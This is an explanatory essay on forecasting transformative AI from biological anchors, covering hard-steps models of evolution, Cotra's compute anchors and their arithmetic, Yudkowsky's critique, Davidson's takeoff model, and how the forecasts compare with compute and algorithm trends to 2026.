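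In his model, evolution has to pass through a number of necessary steps. A step is hard if its expected waiting time is longer than the whole habitable period. Suppose there are n hard steps in a fixed order, and each has a small, constant chance per year of happening once the previous one is complete. The chance that one hard step happens within time t is roughly proportional to t, since twice as many years give it twice as many opportunities. The chance that all n happen is proportional to tⁿ, and requiring the right order only divides this by a fixed number. So among the planets that succeed before the habitable period ends at time T, the share that had already succeeded by time t is:

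(t/T)ⁿ

On successful planets, the timing of the hard steps doesn't depend on how difficult each one is. The steps fall like n points scattered at random along a line of length T. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps with the same average length, so the average time between hard steps is T/(n + 1), as is the average time left after the last one.

For Earth, t is 4.5 billion years and T is 5.6 billion. With seven hard steps, (4.5/5.6)⁷ is just over 0.21, so about 21% of successful planets would have completed them as early as Earth did. The same formula gives the figures for other numbers of steps.

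| Hard steps | Successful planets at least as early as Earth | Average time left (billion years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 52% | 1.4 |
| 6 | 27% | 0.8 |
| 12 | 7% | 0.4 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 3 in 10 billion | 0.06 |

Shulman and Bostrom take this as evidence that there were fewer than eight hard steps. The evidence for that limit is fairly weak, because an outcome with a 21% chance is not very surprising, and the share does not fall below 5% until there are 14 steps. The model does rule out hundreds of hard steps, and therefore the idea that luck steadily sped up evolution all the way to humans.

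We can infer much less from timing about how hard each step was. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, illustrates this with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so almost everyone fails. In one successful attempt, the times were about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The first two times give some idea of how easy those locks were. The last three are nearly the same, even though the hardest of those locks is a hundred times as hard as the easiest. Even if the hardest lock took a million years on average, its time in a successful attempt would be close to those of the other two hard locks, because anyone who opened all five within the hour must have opened each one quickly.

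Carter originally allowed only one or two hard steps, because he expected life on Earth to last as long as the Sun's hydrogen, or about another five billion years. After climate research cut this to about one billion years, he raised the number to between four and eight in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007). He favours six: the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, large animals and human intelligence. The remaining time is still uncertain. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates from 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. If the longest is correct, two or three steps would fit best.

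Others have used the model to explain why there are no visible aliens. Hanson proposed that a "Great Filter" of one or more very unlikely steps lies between lifeless matter and civilisations that colonise space, though some of it may still be ahead of humanity. In 2021 he modelled "grabby" civilisations, which expand and take over the space around them. Ahuja and Schmidt report that this model gives an estimate of about 6 hard steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12, and a median scenario of one grabby civilisation per 1e20 planets. Also in 2021, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg, Drexler and Bonsall argued from humanity's late arrival that life rarely leads to intelligence. Brewer and colleagues agree with the direction of this argument but regard the evidence as weak.

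### Late arrival without luck

Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. In their account, complex cells, animals and humans each became possible only once the Earth's environment had changed enough, and humans arrived late because the conditions they need took billions of years to develop.

They also question the usual evidence that a step was hard, which is that it happened only once. Eyes evolved perhaps 40 separate times, so they were clearly not a hard step. But a step that looks unique may have happened in several lineages, only one of which survived. They offer this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted Carter.

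It also concedes that the five most popular candidates are fairly evenly spaced, averaging 0.84 billion years apart, as the model seems to predict. This is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the model predicts equal gaps only on average. Individual gaps should vary by nearly as much as their average length, so real hard steps would usually look more irregular than this. Carter also chose his list partly because it fitted the model.

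Oxygen is a good test of the disagreement, because large animals need a lot of it and the air had too little until roughly the last billion years. If the delay had nothing to do with life, the period in which large animals could evolve started only then and is now about half over, which one or two hard steps would explain. Carter prefers a theory in which sexual reproduction led to more varied life, whose buried remains took carbon out of circulation and left more oxygen in the air. In that case, the delay was the result of a hard step. The environmental explanation is more encouraging for an estimate of compute, because engineers building AI would not face the same delay.

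*Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) compares the hypotheses that life starts quickly and slowly on planets like Earth. A recent genetic study dates the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago, only about 0.2 billion years after the oceans formed. Kipping calculates the minimum odds in favour of a quick start by dividing the lifespan of the biosphere by twice the time life took to appear, which gives 5.3/(2 × 0.2), or about 13 to 1. With only the oldest fossils, at 3.7 billion years, the odds are about 4 to 1. The calculation already allows for the selection effect that, if intelligence evolves slowly, it can only appear where life started early. But the higher odds depend on the new date, and planets like Earth may themselves be rare.

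Kipping treats everything between the first life and intelligence as one random step, which probably makes the result look stronger than it is. If the origin of life was one of two hard steps, it would fall within the first 0.2 billion years on about 8% of successful planets. With six hard steps this rises to 21%, because more steps have to fit into the same time. Brewer and colleagues also find that an early start can't rule out that life starts at a very low rate. As the assumed rate falls, the probability of seeing life start so early levels off above zero, because observers only exist on planets where life did start. Someone who initially thought a slow origin a thousand times as likely as a quick one should still favour a slow origin after seeing evidence of 13 to 1 for a quick one.

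### Converting luck into compute

Ege Erdil concluded that the correction for selection effects is probably no more than six orders of magnitude. The obvious correction is much larger. If only one planet in 1e20 succeeds, multiplying 1e41 FLOP by 1e20 gives 1e61 FLOP, which would make the evolution anchor almost useless as an upper bound. As Ahuja and Schmidt explain, Erdil combined Hanson's model with John Schulman's remark that N independent computations are much less useful than one computation that runs N times as long.

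Hard steps make one long run more likely to succeed than several short ones. If a planet completes only three of six steps before its time runs out, the next planet has to start again, whereas a longer run keeps the steps it has already completed. For the same amount of compute, doubling the length of a run with six hard steps multiplies the chance of success by 2⁶, or 64, while adding a second planet only doubles it.

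To make up for a chance of one in 1e20, the run therefore has to be longer by a factor of the sixth root of 1e20, which is about 10^3.3, or 2,000. That would raise Cotra's figure to 2e44 FLOP. The run would need to be only about 50 times longer with twelve hard steps, but about five million times longer with three, which is slightly more than Erdil's limit allows.

This works only while every step stays hard. Suppose that five of the six steps each had a one in ten chance of happening in the time available and the sixth had a chance of one in 1e15, which again gives one in 1e20 overall. A run 2,000 times longer would complete the five easier steps but almost certainly fail at the sixth, and engineers would need something like 1e15 times as much compute. As with the locks, we can't use the timing of evolution to distinguish this case from one in which all six steps were equally hard. Erdil's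 limit therefore depends on the assumption that the steps were about equally hard, and there is no direct evidence for that.

A longer run of evolution wouldn't overcome some kinds of bad luck. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the first nervous system to evolve might fill the available niches and keep out better designs. If most first designs were dead ends, only a fresh start would help, which engineers could make deliberately. The figure of 1e20 also depends on Hanson's model being right. At one success in 1e1000 planets, even six equally hard steps would need a run about 1e167 times longer.

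On the other hand, the estimate needs correcting only for luck in the part of evolution that engineers have to repeat. Cotra's count starts with the first nervous systems, and most of the steps on Carter's list came before them. If the luck was spread evenly over six steps, each had a chance of about one in 2,000, so a single hard step in the evolution of the brain would multiply the compute by about 2,000. If there was no such step, no correction is needed.

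Erdil argues for this last possibility. He thinks all the abilities relevant to general intelligence may have developed in the last 10 million years, since around when the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split from those of gorillas. Hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart on average, which would put the last one about 300 million years ago. Everything that matters for AI would then have come afterwards, through ordinary evolution.

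But the timing doesn't rule out a hard step in the last 10 million years. Observers appear only once the last necessary step is complete, so that step would look recent to them even if it was hard. A random 10-million-year stretch has only about a 1% chance of containing one of six hard steps, but this figure doesn't apply to the most recent stretch, because it isn't chosen at random. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude only that at most one hard step has happened in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees split.

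Carter counts the large human brain as such a step. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) proposes symbolic language as one of two great bottlenecks, the other being the genetic code. A code and its interpreter are useless without each other, so they have to develop together. This conjecture offers a reason why the final stage could have been very unlikely even though it was short. AI would not necessarily require more compute as a result, because designers who train a system on human writing may not need to repeat that step.

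## Turning the estimates into a forecast and checking it

The lifetime and evolution figures are seventeen orders of magnitude apart, too far to give a useful date. Cotra gave those two anchors only 15% of the weight in her forecast. She put 75% on four anchors that lie between them, for which she based a model's computing speed on the brain's and estimated the amount of training from experience with machine learning.

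### The neural-network and genome anchors

All four describe a model that uses 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain. A subjective second is however long the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. The training compute is then:

FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

Cotra took the trends of 2020 to suggest that the number of data points grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters. For the three neural-network anchors, she assumed 3e14 parameters, about as many as existing designs would have at that speed.

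The length of a data point is harder to estimate. Cotra calls it the horizon length: how much experience a model must process before it is clear whether a change to the model helped. This is clear immediately for a model that predicts the next word, but it might take months for one that learns to run a company. She split the range into short horizons (one second to 17 minutes), medium ones (up to 12 days) and long ones (up to 32 years). Moving up a category makes the typical horizon about 1,000 times as long and multiplies the compute by about 3,000, from 1e31 FLOP to 3e34 and then 1e38.

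The case for long horizons comes from evolution. People can learn a complex new skill in a few months, and natural selection could favour that ability only through its effects on whole lifetimes. If a model has to acquire this ability the same way, each data point may have to cover months or years. But a model may apply what it learns on short tasks to longer ones. OpenAI's Dota 2 system had a horizon of only about two minutes but played games of about 20 minutes very well, largely because it was good at fast tactical fighting.

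The genome anchor keeps the same speed but assumes only 7.5e8 parameters, one for each byte of human DNA. Its horizons range from one to 32 years and average about five. Her median of 3e33 FLOP corresponds to roughly two billion data points of five years each. This is far less compute than the long-horizon network needs, because a model with so few parameters needs many fewer data points.

Cotra doubted that researchers could design anything so compact within a few years. Each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per step, compared with between one and a hundred in ordinary networks. She thought it more plausible that a network of normal size would need long horizons for only a genome's worth of its training. Even so, she thought that if the hypothesis were true, researchers would already have had better results. A mouse has about as much DNA as a person, so a few million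 dollars should have been enough to make a mouse-sized model that could learn a new video game in an hour or less, but nobody had made one.

### From training compute to a date

Cotra then weighted the anchors by judgement. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve each requirement every two to three and a half years, up to a limit.

| Anchor | Weight | Median with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Limit on savings from algorithms |
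|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 1e28 | 100-fold |
| Short-horizon network | 20% | 1e31 | 100-fold |
| Genome | 10% | 3e33 | 1,000-fold |
| Medium-horizon network | 30% | 3e34 | 1,000-fold |
| Long-horizon network | 15% | 1e38 | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10% | 1e41 | 100,000-fold |
| None sufficient | 10% | | |

To estimate when a company could afford these amounts of compute, she assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. She expected a dollar to buy 4e17 FLOP in 2025, and the price of compute to halve every two and a half years after that.

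The medium-horizon anchor, for example, starts with a requirement of 3e34 FLOP, which better algorithms would cut to 3e31 by 2044. By then, spending would have reached its limit of about $430 billion, and a dollar would buy about 8e19 FLOP, so that budget would also buy 3e31 FLOP. If the medium-horizon hypothesis is right, there is therefore an even chance that a company could afford to train transformative AI by about 2044. The same arithmetic gives a date in the 2060s for the long-horizon anchor.

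Epoch AI gives the combined result as an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

Other people got very different dates from the same model. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn changed several inputs and found 2025 to 2040 the most likely period. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* uses price and spending forecasts made in a 2022 tournament by superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. With these inputs, the model gives a 35% chance by 2070, but the median superforecaster gave 3.75% when asked directly.

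Some people probably choose a date first and then look for inputs that produce it, but each input is a separate prediction that we can check against events. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost about $35 million by the mid-2020s, and Cotra's estimate of $1 billion turned out to be much closer.

### Yudkowsky's critique and the replies

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to help. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more useful only because people know so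 little about how either would turn it into intelligence.

In his view, the date depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the available hardware, which is why Moravec could be nearly right about computer speeds and still wrong about when human-level AI would arrive.

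Yudkowsky also argued that such estimates are predictably too high, because researchers keep looking for methods that need less compute. Rerunning evolution takes so much compute because it requires almost no understanding of minds. Gradient descent had already lowered the estimate by about ten orders of magnitude, and he expected new methods to bring it closer to the compute needed to run a single brain.

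He doubted that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent such changes. If methods become twice as efficient every two or three years, researchers using the techniques of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, with only 8 to 16 times as much computing power. But in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn to train networks with many layers.

These are strong reasons not to use an anchor as a best guess. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defended the more modest use of anchors to bound the date. He argued that by the time a company can afford to train an enormous model with known methods, somebody will probably have built transformative AI, either that way or more cheaply. On this argument, a new method could bring the date forward but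 not push it back.

Yudkowsky answered that the known methods might not work with any amount of compute. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to Cotra's size would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. But if these methods fail, Cotra's date is no longer an upper limit, and he can't assume that it is too late. He raised this problem himself in the dialogue and conceded that there was "some justice" to it. He then separated the claim that the biological figures are very weak evidence about the date from the claim that Cotra's date happens to be too late for other reasons.

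Cotra used her forecast as a rough central estimate, not purely as a limit, because she expected it to err in both directions. She expected it to be too optimistic about the next few years, when shortages of data or slow safety testing might delay a project that could afford the compute, and too pessimistic about later in the century, because someone would probably have found a different route by then. Yudkowsky's objection therefore applies more to her forecast than to Karnofsky's version.

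Shulman replied that hardware drives progress in software. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and the value of some methods only becomes clear at large scale. Epoch AI notes that many successful deep learning designs were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more compute. Yudkowsky's graph of knowledge therefore partly follows the graph of hardware, though we can't infer from this how much compute human-level AI needs.

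Yudkowsky was also suspicious that Cotra's forecast put the breakthrough thirty years away. He cited a law attributed to Charles Platt that AI forecasts always do this. Karnofsky thought the coincidence meant little, since his own median after reading the report was forty years away and some other readers had medians of fifteen years or less.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Cotra's model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) includes it. The report still uses a training requirement, centred on 1e36 FLOP for AI that can do every cognitive task, which is about thirty times Cotra's medium-horizon median. Less capable systems can do some of these tasks earlier, including some of the work of designing chips and algorithms. This speeds up the growth of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from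 better algorithms. Companies can then train more capable systems sooner, and those systems take over more of the research.

Davidson's central result is that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do 100%. The feedback also moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

Simple division gives almost the same date. GPT-3 took about 1e23 FLOP to train in 2020, and the forecasters expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, effective compute would grow by the thirteen orders of magnitude needed to reach 1e36 in 23 years, by 2043. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo preferred a requirement of 3e29 FLOP, which effective compute would reach in about 12 years, by 2032. The full model would give somewhat different dates because of the feedback, but choosing a different requirement clearly changes the date more than adding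 the feedback did.

### The forecast compared with events

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data for the previous five years. Scott Alexander reports the results in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and thinks most of them apply to Cotra too. Effective compute, which combines physical compute with algorithmic efficiency, had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold. Physical compute alone had grown 3.6-fold a year. Algorithms had become three times as efficient each year instead of the forecast 1.3 times, and this underestimate accounts for about three quarters of the error. With the corrected inputs, Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030.

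Cotra's hardware forecast was very good. At the compute price she projected for 2025, $1 billion would buy a training run of 4e26 FLOP. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, both trained in 2024, took about 3e26 FLOP.

Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from one study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match an early network called AlexNet fell 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a transformative task. Her argument was reasonable, but the adjustment went in the wrong direction. According to Alexander, later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the simple improvements.

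The rate of algorithmic progress is still uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold a year, based on the falling price of running open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* proposes a far higher rate, based on the compute needed to match the ability of earlier models. One objection in the discussion is that newer models may need less training because they use more compute when they answer, which would move part of the compute from training to answering. Progress of sixtyfold a year since 2020 would also mean that the largest runs possible in 2026 had passed the long-horizon anchor. Threefold seems a safer figure for comparing the newest models with Cotra's anchors.

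*Slowdown After 2028* estimates that one of OpenAI's data centres would have enough chips in 2026 for a training run of 4e27 FLOP. Threefold annual improvement in methods multiplies this by about 700 over six years, so the run would be equivalent to one of about 3e30 FLOP with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | Median (FLOP) | A 2026 run as a share of the median | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
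| Lifetime | 1e28 | 300 times | already passed |
| Short-horizon network | 1e31 | about a third | 2027 |
| Genome | 3e33 | 1 in 1,000 | 2029 |
| Medium-horizon network | 3e34 | 1 in 10,000 | 2030 |
| Long-horizon network | 1e38 | 1 in 30 million | 2033 |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 1 in 30 billion | 2036 |

The later dates are probably too early, because physical compute can't keep growing at this rate for long. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* finds that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP will likely be possible by 2030, with electric power as the first constraint. That is 50 times the 2026 figure, or growth of about 2.7-fold a year. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, such a run would be equivalent to about 1e34 FLOP, more than the genome anchor but less than half the medium-horizon one. If Shulman is right that hardware drives software progress, algorithms would also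 improve more slowly.

The 700-fold gain is also well above the 100-fold limit that Cotra set for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. Either her limit was too low, or some of the measured gain would not help to train transformative AI.

The largest training runs passed Cotra's lifetime median in about 2024, and a run of 4e27 FLOP would also pass Kokotajlo's 3e29. AI cannot yet do every cognitive task, and the world economy is not growing by 30% a year, so both figures now look too low. They may be only slightly too low, since companies need time to put a new model to use.

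Progress on longer tasks is evidence about the horizon length. Alexander cites METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and measures how long a person would need for the tasks they can complete. In February 2026 the limit was approaching one day, and by December the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Alexander rules out the anchor based on seconds because models can already do most tasks that take a person seconds, yet they are not AGI.

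But Cotra's horizon is the length of experience needed for feedback in training, not the length of task the finished model can do. Today's models learned much of what they know by predicting text one token at a time, although reinforcement learning on longer tasks has added to it. If they can now work for a day or more, short-horizon training carries over to long tasks better than Cotra feared. This is evidence for the short-horizon anchor, and the 20% she gave it now looks too low.

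Yudkowsky's prediction that scaling would soon stop working has done badly. Alexander finds no change of method since 2020 large enough to overturn Cotra's framework, though he counts giving models more compute while they answer as a smaller break in the trend. Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's forecast date was too late, and by 2022 she had moved her median to 2040.

The feedback in Davidson's model can't explain most of the error, because Alexander thought in February 2026 that it had barely begun to have an effect. By December, AI was writing most of the leading companies' code and doing a growing share of their research, so the feedback may affect the next few years much more than it did the last five.
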